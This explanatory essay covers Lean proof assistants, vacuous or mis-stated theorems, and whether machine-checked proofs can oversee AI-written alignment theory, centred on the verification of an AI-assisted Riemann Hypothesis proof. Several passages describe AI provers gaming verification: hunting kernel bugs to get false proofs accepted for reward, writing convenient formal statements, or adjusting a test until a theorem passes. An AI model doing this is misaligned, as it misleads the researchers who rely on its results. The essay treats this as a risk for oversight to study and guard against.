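# Formal proof assistants and AI-generated alignment theory: what machine-checked proofs establish and what they leave open

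## What a proof assistant checks and what agent foundations asks of it

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs as code in a formal language. AI systems most often use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers in agent foundations look for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, goals, decisions, trust and self-reference.

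The two fields meet because AI systems now write long proofs that Lean accepts. In July 2024, AI systems achieved a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean FRO's *About*, the history kept by the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped establish a stronger bound of 186 on gaps between primes, also formalized in Lean. If mathematicians can accept such proofs without reading them line by line, perhaps alignment researchers could accept AI-written theory about agents in the same way, but that depends on what exactly the machine checks.

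### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers, and a function that doubles a number has the type ℕ → ℕ. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is a term (an expression) of that type. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, reads the notation `t : p` as the assertion that t is a proof of p. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the claimed type, as compilers do for ordinary programming languages.

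*Lean: A Different Take on Verification*, from the MIT lecture notes of Freer and Subramanian (2026), gives a small example of a statement treated as a type. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The statement "3 is odd" is then a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type, namely the pair of k = 1 and a proof that 3 = 2·1 + 1. No such pair exists for 4, so the type "4 is odd" is empty.

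A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "for every n, Q holds of n" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of Q for that number. A theorem with hypotheses is therefore a function whose inputs are proofs of those hypotheses, and most of what can go wrong with a formal statement follows from this.

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They call tactics, which are small programs that search for a term, or leave the search to an AI system. The kernel then checks the finished term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them, and Freer and Subramanian put the official version at about 8,000 lines of C++. They compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, since the search can be complicated and unreliable as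 long as a small trusted checker examines the result. A bug in a tactic, or a language model that guesses, can waste time but cannot by itself get a false proof accepted. The kernel can have bugs too, and Lean's release note of July 2026 reports a fix for one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of anything. But a kernel is much easier to examine than the AI system that wrote the proof.

### Axioms, placeholders and the library

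In Lean, an axiom declares that a term of some type exists without constructing it, which amounts to declaring a statement true without proof. Lean accepts an axiom even if the statement is false. The textbook shows this by adding an axiom that asserts a contradiction and then deriving 1 = 0 from it in one line.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. The first makes logically equivalent statements equal. The second makes elements equal if a construction declares them equivalent, as in building the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The third allows choosing an element from any collection known to be non-empty.

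The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning and records the gap as an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, which is convenient during work on a long argument. According to Lean's reference manual, the editor shows its double check mark next to a theorem even when an earlier lemma it depends on still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem. If the list contains only the standard three, the proof is complete; if it contains `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. Any other name is an additional declared assumption, and the proof establishes the theorem only if that assumption holds. This check is worth running every time on AI-written code because, as Freer and Subramanian note, a language model may find a workaround that makes the code compile even without any intention to deceive.

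The command lists axioms but not the hypotheses in the theorem itself. An author who cannot prove a lemma can therefore add it to the theorem as a hypothesis, and it will not appear in the axiom list.

Mathlib, the community library of checked mathematics, supplies most of what a Lean author builds on, including the real numbers, algebra, topology, measure theory and number theory. In *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture on AI translation of mathematics into proof assistants, Naskręcki (2026) counts 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions in July 2026. Freer and Subramanian reported 266,437 theorems for March, which implies an increase of more than 16,000 in about four months. An author who uses Mathlib's definition of a prime relies on one that many others have used, so a mistake in it would have surfaced long ago.

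An author who needs mathematics that Mathlib doesn't cover has to formalize it. Freer and Subramanian describe a formalization of a theorem about exchangeable random sequences (sequences whose probabilities do not change when they are reordered) that took over 43,000 lines, with most of the effort going into background missing from the library. Mathlib has even less on agents and trust, which are not standard mathematical objects. Whoever formalizes a theorem about them usually has to write the definitions as well as the proof.

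### A fact about primes, stated well and badly

Take the claim "every prime above 2 is odd", which Naskręcki uses to show how a checked theorem can miss its target. A formal statement is faithful if its content is that of the informal claim, neither more nor less. This one is faithful:

```lean
∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p
```

In words, the theorem is that for every natural number p, if p is prime and greater than 2, then p is odd. A proof of it is a function that takes a number, a proof that the number is prime and a proof that it is greater than 2, and returns a proof that it is odd. If p were even, 2 would divide it. Since a prime's only divisors are 1 and itself, p would have to be 2, which contradicts the condition that p is greater than 2.

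Now a theorem that Naskręcki calls a "compiling lie":

```lean
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

The theorem's name and conclusion are right, but it is vacuous because its hypotheses require p to be prime and equal to 4, which no number can be. The proof substitutes 4 for p, then has Lean compute that 4 is not prime. This contradicts the hypothesis that p is prime, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Seen as a function, the theorem can never be applied, because nobody can supply its inputs. The same hypotheses would prove just as easily that p is even. The kernel is correct to accept the theorem, since it is true.

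The problem with "p = 4" is obvious to any reader, but in a longer development the conflict may be between two conditions in different files, each sensible on its own. Naskręcki's main case study, a formalization of a paper that builds the elementary functions from a single operation, contains a mild real instance of this problem. Some of its corollaries depend on a condition that no example in the project satisfies. These corollaries are logically sound but may be vacuous, and the project labels them accordingly. An AI system told to produce a finished theorem might omit the label.

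A formal statement can also be too weak:

```lean
∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → p < 100 → Odd p
```

This statement has real content because 24 primes satisfy its conditions, and a proof could check them one at a time. It passes the check because it is true. The error arises only when someone takes it as proof of the English sentence "every prime above 2 is odd."

A statement that is too strong behaves differently. Leave out the condition that p exceeds 2:

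```lean
∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → Odd p
```

The number 2 refutes this, so there is no proof for the kernel to accept. An AI prover that tries and fails here has done its user a favour, because the failure points to the missing condition. Over-strong statements get through when a definition has shifted as well. Suppose the author writes a private definition of oddness and lets k range over the rational numbers ℚ instead of the natural numbers:

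```lean
def Odd' (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℚ, (n : ℚ) = 2 * k + 1
```

Every number now counts as "odd", including 2, with k = ½. The statement that every prime is `Odd'` has a one-line proof, and a reader who takes `Odd'` to mean ordinary oddness will believe something false. The definition differs from the correct one by a single symbol, and it sits outside the theorem, where a hurried reader may not look.

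Mathlib's conventions can produce the same effect even when nobody has made a mistake. Functions in Lean usually return a value for every input, so Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists. Freer and Subramanian point to a Mathlib lemma that gives the derivative of x to the power p as p times x to the power p − 1, with no conditions. For the square root at zero, the lemma gives a slope of 0, although the graph has a vertical tangent there and no derivative. The lemma is correct about Lean's derivative function, and a separate lemma includes the proper conditions, but a reader who knows only textbook calculus will misread the first.

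In all these cases the kernel compares a proof with a formal statement, not with the English sentence. Lean's manual therefore separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and even the strictest checking procedure in the manual assumes that the statement contains no human error.

### What agent foundations is after

Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, describes the field as a search for a mathematical formulation of what it means to be an agent, to answer questions about how agents may act and how to build them safely. Altair compares this to Newton's *Principia*, which made questions about motion answerable, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which did the same for questions about what computers can do in principle. Altair wants proofs as a way to understand how systems behave, and explicitly disclaims the aim of certifying that a machine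 is safe.

The questions in agent foundations are easy to ask but hard to make precise. One is how to measure whether optimization, meaning a process that steers a system into a small set of outcomes, is happening inside that system. Another is whether anything that reliably succeeds across many different environments must contain a model of its environment. A third comes from Abram Demski, whose research is described on his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Demski works with logical inductors, which are idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to claims, including mathematical ones, and improve those probabilities as they keep thinking. He uses one inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when one should trust the other.

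Altair expected even incremental results in this kind of work to take years, and hoped for a substantial body of them by the end of six. That is slow compared with AI development, which is why AI research assistants are appealing. The hope that they will help depends on AI capabilities improving gradually, so that for a time AI systems can do competent mathematics while people can still supervise and correct them. Theory developed in that period could inform the design of later, stronger systems. A sudden jump in capability would leave no such period, or one too short to use.

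If the period exists and the assistants are productive, somebody must still decide which of their results to believe, and this is harder in agent foundations than in most AI research. If a model proposes a better training method, its users can train with it and look at the outcome. Altair is unsure what role, if any, experiments have in agent foundations. The field studies a phenomenon that its researchers expect to be powerful and dangerous, and that they want to understand in advance. Altair adds that people may get only one chance to build such a system safely, so waiting for a wrong theory to fail in practice is not an acceptable test.

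Work in agent foundations can be corrected to some extent. Altair keeps a list of examples, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that holds water in, and biological evolution, and a proposed definition of optimization should clarify whether each counts as optimization. Altair also thinks that theories in the field could make predictions. Still, a commenter on the agenda asks how anyone would know whether the progress was real, and the replies rely largely on research taste, which is hard to automate and slow for people to apply.

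That leaves expert reading, which is hard to keep up with given the volume of AI output. In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way to oversee AI, a researcher relays a colleague's worry that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim, trust and move on. With Lean, nobody needs to check the steps of a proof that the kernel has accepted. How much effort this saves readers depends on how much of their work was checking those steps.

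### Four matches between a proof and the world

Suppose an AI assistant delivers a theorem on Demski's question. Stated in English, the theorem is that if an AI forecaster passes test T, then a human forecaster can trust it, in the sense that she expects to do at least as well with its probabilities as with her own. The assistant supplies a Lean file that compiles, and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. For the theorem to bear on a decision about a real AI system, four things have to match.

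1. **The proof matches the formal statement.** The kernel checks this, and for practical purposes it settles the matter.

2. **The formal statement matches the prose.** A difference between the two is a *statement gap*. The Lean version of test T might be so demanding that no forecaster passes, which makes the theorem vacuous. It might require the AI's probabilities to equal the human's at all times, which makes the theorem true and useless.

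3. **The prose matches the intuition.** A *concept gap* is a difference between a precise definition and the intuitive concept it is meant to capture. The theorem equates trust with a willingness to adopt somebody's probabilities. A person may adopt the forecasts of a weather service every morning and still not want it to run her affairs, and she may think that trust also requires some assurance that the other party will not exploit her.

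4. **The intuition matches reality.** A *model gap* is a difference between a theorem's assumptions and the real systems to which people apply it. The guarantees for logical inductors hold in the limit of unlimited thinking time. A real AI system has a finite budget, and its forecasts may change the events that they are about.

For the theorem about primes, the only danger was the statement gap. Mathematicians have agreed for more than two thousand years on what "prime" and "odd" mean, and no one relies on the theorem to describe a physical machine. The impressive record of AI-written Lean proofs in pure mathematics is therefore evidence mostly about the first two matches. It may even overstate how well formal statements match prose, because those proofs use Mathlib's well-tested definitions. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, a study of whether AI models exploit the freedom to write convenient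 formal statements, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) regard the gap between valid proof and faithful translation as especially acute when models construct their axioms from scratch, with no library to constrain them. Formalizing a new theory of agents is close to that situation.

The gaps also require different work. Someone who reads Lean can find a statement gap by comparing the code with the English, and AI systems can help with the comparison. For a concept gap, there is no second text to compare, only people's judgements about cases, which may conflict. Finding a model gap requires facts about actual AI systems, which more careful definitions can't supply. Altair's agenda already includes standards for the last two: the mathematics should capture the relevant aspects of the intuitive concept, and the results should apply to the real world, "even if through a long chain of approximations".

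## The view that people need to check only the statements

If a machine can check a proof of any length, a person who wants to rely on an AI-written theorem may only need to read what the theorem states. Brando Miranda, a computer scientist at Stanford, defends this view in *Asking the Right Question*. He presents it as a method of scalable oversight, which means a way for people to supervise AI work that is too long or too difficult for them to check unaided. The argument has four premises:

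1. Proofs of important results are often too long for anyone to check line by line, but their statements are short.
2. A machine can check a formal proof of any length automatically.
3. The result of that check does not depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the proof.
4. Checking that a short formal statement says what people mean is far cheaper than checking a long proof.

People can therefore leave the proofs to the machine and concentrate on checking the statements, including the definitions and assumptions they contain.

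### Why proofs are costly for people and cheap for machines

Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The statement takes one line, but the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's formal proof, which AI generated in 11 days, is 13 million lines long.

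In 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the arrangement greengrocers use to stack oranges. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* examined the proof for four years and then said they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. Hales responded by starting a project to write the proof in a form that a machine could check. The project ran from 2003 to 2014, took about 20 person-years of work and produced some 500,000 lines.

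Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding one. As Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems*, a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, too many to try them all. For Metamath, another proof assistant, a 300-line program can check a proof in time proportional to its length.

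For the same reason, the check does not depend on the author's honesty. In an ordinary paper, an author can cover a gap with confident prose, and a tired referee may miss it. A kernel accepts a step only if a rule permits it, whatever prose accompanies the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people can validate proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

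Honest mistakes are a problem too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, 290 of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena project blog. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, and a formal proof with a wrong sign would not have compiled.

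Miranda argues that the statement, its definitions and its assumptions are together much smaller than the proof, and small enough for a person to understand properly. He doesn't claim that checking them is trivial. He calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all, and he expects people who skim statements to get into trouble, as they do when they skim proofs. He also thinks the alternative, expert review, is getting worse because experts cannot keep up as AI-written arguments go beyond what they could produce themselves.

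### Guarantees for machines, and a search for theory

Tegmark and Omohundro made a similar argument three years earlier, but they wanted guarantees about machines rather than theorems about agents. They proposed that powerful computers should run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a given specification. The hardware would check the proof first and refuse to run the program if the check failed. They would apply the same rule to drones, chip factories and machines that synthesize DNA. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it. Under their scheme, the design software would release a design only with a proof that it is safe for people, and the synthesis machine would require the same kind of proof before making any DNA.

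They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. AI would take over most of this. People would remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping them make sure it includes everything they want. The specification has the same role here as the theorem statement has for Miranda.

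Some specifications are much easier to write than others. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They give "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of a complex requirement, and recommend starting with easier problems. Even an easy specification has to describe the physical equipment correctly, or the proof won't apply to the actual equipment.

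In a more ambitious form of the view, language models would search for alignment theory as well as prove it. The assumption is that problems such as corrigibility (how to build an AI that lets people correct it) have simple mathematical solutions. Expected utility maximization (choosing the action with the best probability-weighted outcome) and logical inductors are simple in this sense. Such solutions are hard to find but easy to recognize, so an expert might need only a few days to judge one.

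A model could then train by inventing mathematical structures and proving theorems about them. It would score highly when the structure was simple and its theorems were short and useful. Researchers could measure a theorem's usefulness by generating random statements and checking how often the theorem helps to prove or refute them. The false equation 1 = 2 would be extremely useful by that measure, since anything follows from it, but requiring a checked proof excludes it. Researchers would add their own requirements and adjust them after looking at the results. They would also have to keep the output away from anyone who would rush to run it, because a search for simple structures could find a simple design for a dangerous AI.

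Under this plan, people would read a few definitions and short theorems and ignore the search that produced them. But scoring structures by how useful they are for proving random statements favors those that are useful in mathematics generally, whether or not they have anything to do with corrigibility. The connection to corrigibility has to come from the requirements that people add and from the experts who are supposed to recognize the solution when they see it.

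### The Riemann Hypothesis

The best evidence for the view so far dates from 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The problem had been open since 1859. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean files, but no proof that a person could read.

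The files contain about 17 million lines. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument Claude had worked out. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in early December that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. It also reported that the Clay Institute was still undecided about the prize, whose rules date from before AI could do such work.

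Specialists accepted the proof in one day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities that the Lean FRO endorsed, appeared on 21 November and expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. It goes through four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier for anyone faced with AI-written Lean. The questions are whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in Lean.

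The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to all complex numbers except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part ½, which would mean that the primes lie along the number line about as evenly as they could. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis fits on one line. In words, if `riemannZeta` is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.

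A careful reader would check two details. The definition gives the excluded zeros as −2(n + 1), where a textbook might have −2n, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and −2n would put 0 on the list. The definition also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined. Mathlib assigns a value there, as it does for undefined derivatives, but the exclusion means that this value doesn't affect the definition.

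The only unfamiliar name in the line is `riemannZeta`, and Alpöge did not write its definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a paper on the theory behind it, had already presented a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. The same project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, that an arithmetic progression contains infinitely many primes if its first term and its step share no common factor. The proof uses L-functions, close relatives of the zeta function, and a serious mistake in the definitions would probably have blocked it. Experts in Lean and in number theory had already done the human part of the work, vetting the statement, by the time Alpöge's proof appeared.

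A comparable case is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the community had run the proof through checkers they built themselves, and it passed. Lean had settled whether the proof was valid, but mathematicians still argued about whether the theorem's statement answered the original question. Miranda would expect any remaining disagreement to be about the statement.

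### Proofs from an untrusted author

A determined author might attack the checker itself. In 2023 Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification for AI safety, imagined an alien that sends a one-gigabyte file named "Riemann.v", where .v marks a file for the proof assistant Rocq. Suppose Rocq accepts it. Should the recipient believe the Riemann Hypothesis?

Proof assistants sometimes have bugs that let a false proof through. Lean had one in 2026, and the public issue tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, lists dozens of reports of ways to prove a contradiction, most of them now closed. These bugs are rare, and a mathematician who makes a mistake will probably never hit one, because he isn't looking for them. An alien might look for them, and so might an AI system if its developers train it by rewarding accepted proofs, because a false proof that is accepted gets the same reward as a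 real one. People mostly developed these programs for cooperative users, so years of honest use are weak evidence about what a hostile author could do.

The verification of Alpöge's proof shows how much people can do about this. Compiling Lean source code means running a program. In his Xena post, Buzzard recommends care even at this stage. He put Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the community separated the proof from the program that builds it. They exported all the definitions and proof terms to a data file, which contains nothing to run, and gave that file to the checkers. Dozens of people compiled the library on their own machines and got the same file. It is about 62 gigabytes unpacked, considerably larger than the alien's file.

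Several kernels, written independently and in different programming languages, then checked the export. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a public log, records the checks he ran at MIT. A kernel called nanoda accepted the whole export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in just over three minutes. A third program, lean4lean, checked the compiled library one module at a time and accepted all 175,187 modules, though five needed a higher limit on computing steps than the default.

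Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that checking a proof with several versions of the kernel helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A hostile author would need a proof that all of them accept. If each of three kernels had an independent 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a million. Real kernels are not fully independent, because they implement the same logic and a flaw in that logic would affect all of them.

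For this reason the joint statement gives special weight to con-leche and a related checker, con-ron. Both come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Someone who trusts set theory therefore has no separate reason to worry about Lean's logic. Hales supports the same conclusion with a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra assumptions about very large sets.

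It is unclear whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the complete export. The joint statement lists it among the programs that had checked the export, but Sutherland's log of 20 November shows that it had accepted every module separately and was still running on the complete export. According to a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the log's 22 November update still listed that run as unfinished. Someone else's run may have finished first. The uncertainty makes little difference to the result, since other kernels had accepted the complete export.

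Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a product of the company behind the proof helped audit it. This would be a serious weakness if his log were the only evidence, but he also published the exported files, the commands to check them, and their hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks without help from Sutherland, Alpöge or Claude.

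Since a kernel does not reject invented axioms, Sutherland listed the axioms that the library's five main theorems depend on. These theorems include the Riemann Hypothesis and its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions. He found only Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. This comparison would have exposed any change to Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

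The last defence is to fix the statement in advance. The community wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two independent tools then compared this statement, including the definitions it depends on, with the one that Alpöge's library proves, and found that they match. People could therefore find out what the library proves by reading the challenge file, which the author of the proof had not written, instead of searching through 17 million lines.

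The same comparison can also reveal a mismatch that involves no deception. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

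These defences are a good answer to the alien. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong with the Riemann proof at about zero, and it is hard to see a remaining weakness that would justify a much higher figure. But people checked the proof this thoroughly because it settled the most famous open problem in mathematics. An ordinary lemma about forecasters won't attract dozens of volunteers with large computers, and Buzzard notes that nobody has yet run the tests systematically on many of OpenAI's papers. Alignment researchers who wanted this level of assurance would have to make the checks routine, which looks feasible because most of the work is automatic and the tools are public.

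### When the statement is long

The Riemann Hypothesis is an unusually favourable case because its definitions were already in Mathlib. Buzzard gives two examples from pure mathematics whose definitions were not. One is the Hodge conjecture, a geometry problem that also carries a Clay prize. A recent formalization of its statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

The other is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Most of these groups belong to infinite families, but 26, called the sporadic groups, do not. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic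 groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

This argument is reasonable, although it sounds circular. If the library had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and would have no proof. The argument works because mathematicians had already proved the classification and knew the correct list.

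A new theory of agents has no such list. Suppose an AI system defines "trustworthy", writes a test for it, and proves that every forecaster that passes the test is trustworthy. Even if the definition were bad, the system could have adjusted the test until the theorem was true, so the proof is no evidence that the definition is good. People would have to read and judge the definitions themselves, and for a theory built from scratch these might run to thousands of lines.

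Miranda suspects that mathematics can express most of what people care about, including love. Even if he is right, people must still be able to read the formal statements and agree that they say what was meant, as number theorists could with the zeta function long before anyone had a proof. For alignment theory, the view therefore assumes that statements about agents, goals and trust are also short once their definitions are included, and that people agree on those definitions.

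## The view that proof was never the hard part

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. One condition rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The proof is short and undisputed, but people in AI alignment still argue about whether the theorem gives any reason to expect a powerful AI system to behave like a utility maximizer. A Lean proof of the theorem would not settle their disagreements, which are about what counts as a preference in such a system and why the system would meet the conditions.

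On the view that proof was never the hard part, the slow work in most of agent foundations is finding the right definitions and questions, so making proofs easier would do little to speed up the field. If proofs take up a fifth of a researcher's time, for instance, even instant proofs would make the research only 1.25 times as fast.

### Theorems that have to be about something

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that the field is neither a science, whose theories have to explain observations and predict new ones, nor mathematics, whose theorems only have to follow from their axioms. Its researchers want to understand something in the real world, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical. They believe that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, but they don't yet know exactly what agency is, so they are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

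Altair again compares agent foundations to the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing defined a computing machine as a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and proved that no such machine can solve certain well-defined problems. His proofs mattered because the definition captured what people meant by following a procedure. Altair notes that once researchers had this definition, they could make progress on important questions without going back to check it against reality. An AI prover would have been very useful to them after 1936, but would have had little to work on before then. Agent foundations is still looking for its equivalent of Turing's definition.

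Altair doesn't expect experiments to supply one. Building powerful agents in order to study them would be dangerous, and current AI models do not show the behaviour in question. In Altair's opinion, researchers already have the information they need but don't understand it.

A commenter disputes this at length under the post. The commenter suspects that computation was unusually easy to formalize, and that people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the many that did not. The commenter also sees no reason to trust a theory of agency that explains nothing about humans or current AI systems, since both are available as test cases. Another reader replied with a list of ideas that began with thought alone, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic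 crystal. The commenter answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test them, and that mathematics gives an impression of certainty that is unjustified until someone shows that the model fits the problem.

Altair and the critic disagree about whether good definitions come from thinking or from experiments, but neither expects them to come from proving more theorems. The critic's last point is especially worrying for AI-written theory, because a machine-checked proof strengthens the impression of certainty without making the model more likely to fit reality.

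### A case where the proof was missing

The field's history has at least one clear counterexample, which involves natural latents. These are hidden variables that capture what two observations have in common. Suppose two people each flip the same bent coin ten thousand times. Once you know the coin's bias, one person's results don't help you predict the other's. You can also estimate the bias well from either person's results alone. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent of the two sets of results. Researchers hope that natural latents will explain why different minds form the same concepts.

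The researchers worked with two definitions of a natural latent. A *stochastic* natural latent may remain partly random after both observations, but each observation must add little information about it once the other is known. The *deterministic* definition is stricter and requires each observation alone to almost fix the latent's value. The researchers conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with a comparable error. They offered a bounty for a proof and spent most of four months on the problem themselves. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, writing that they had been "bottlenecked pretty hard" on it. Then one step turned out to be invalid, and they could not repair it. They found a new proof a year later.

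The faulty step came from an earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. It concerns a hidden variable Λ and two observations, X₁ and X₂, each of which carries nearly all the available information about Λ. The claim was that if Λ is replaced by a variable drawn at random using only one of the observations, each observation will still carry nearly all the available information about the replacement, within a stated error. The published argument for this claim was wrong.

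While trying to repair the damage, the researchers proved a different lemma, which shows the kind of mathematics involved. Let P be the true joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Λ. Write D(P‖Q) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q approximates P and is zero when they are equal. Now define three approximations to P, all with the same observations:

- In Q, Λ depends on the observations only through X₁.
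- In S, Λ depends on them only through X₂.
- In R, one starts from X₂, draws a value of X₁ that fits it, and then draws Λ from that value.

The lemma is that D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S), so the error from chaining the two approximations is at most the sum of their separate errors. The proof has two steps. First, redrawing Λ from X₂ alone turns P into S and Q into R. Applying the same operation to two distributions that agree on the observations cannot increase the divergence between them, so D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q). Second, a short calculation shows that D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R). Substituting the first inequality gives the lemma.

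Anyone who tried to formalize the original argument in a proof assistant would have got stuck at the invalid step, before the larger theorem came to depend on it. Human readers found the error only after publication. So the claim that proof is never the hard part of agent foundations is too strong.

The failure also led the researchers to rethink how they defined error. They considered measuring it only by predictions about the observations, leaving out the hidden variable, and began listing the properties a useful measure should have. No prover could have made that list for them, because it depends on what they wanted the measure for.

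How much an AI prover would help depends on whether proving comes after the search for definitions or is part of it. Suppose a researcher has to try 20 definitions before finding a good one, and each takes a week to think of and four weeks to test by working out its consequences. If an AI prover cuts each test to one working day, the search takes 24 weeks instead of 100. That speedup of about 4.2 is much larger than the 1.25 in the earlier example, because checked lemmas let the researcher discard bad ideas sooner. But it applies only when a theorem can expose the flaw in a definition, for example by showing that an expected lemma is false, and a definition with all the expected consequences may still describe the wrong thing.

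### Assumptions that no checker questions

By 2023 Dougherty had worked with proof assistants for four years and had made several attempts, each lasting months, to solve alignment. His example of the alien with the gigabyte proof was part of a broader warning that a proof can make people forget about mismatches between a program's specification and the world. He thinks these mismatches do more harm than mistakes in the program. He told a reader that formal methods "do not second guess assumptions".

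The reader had suggested using proof assistants to expose assumptions. Researchers would formalize the main argument of each alignment proposal and make a table with a row for each proposal and a column for each assumption, such as "a model trained only to predict its data does not behave strategically". Nobody could justify such a broad assumption about real systems, but researchers could rank proposals by how believable their assumptions were, and improve the proposals by replacing broad assumptions with better-supported ones. Dougherty doubted that this would involve the hard part of alignment research. He argued that most of the work in such a young field is still implicit, and that formalization starts only after someone has recognized an assumption and written it down as a premise.

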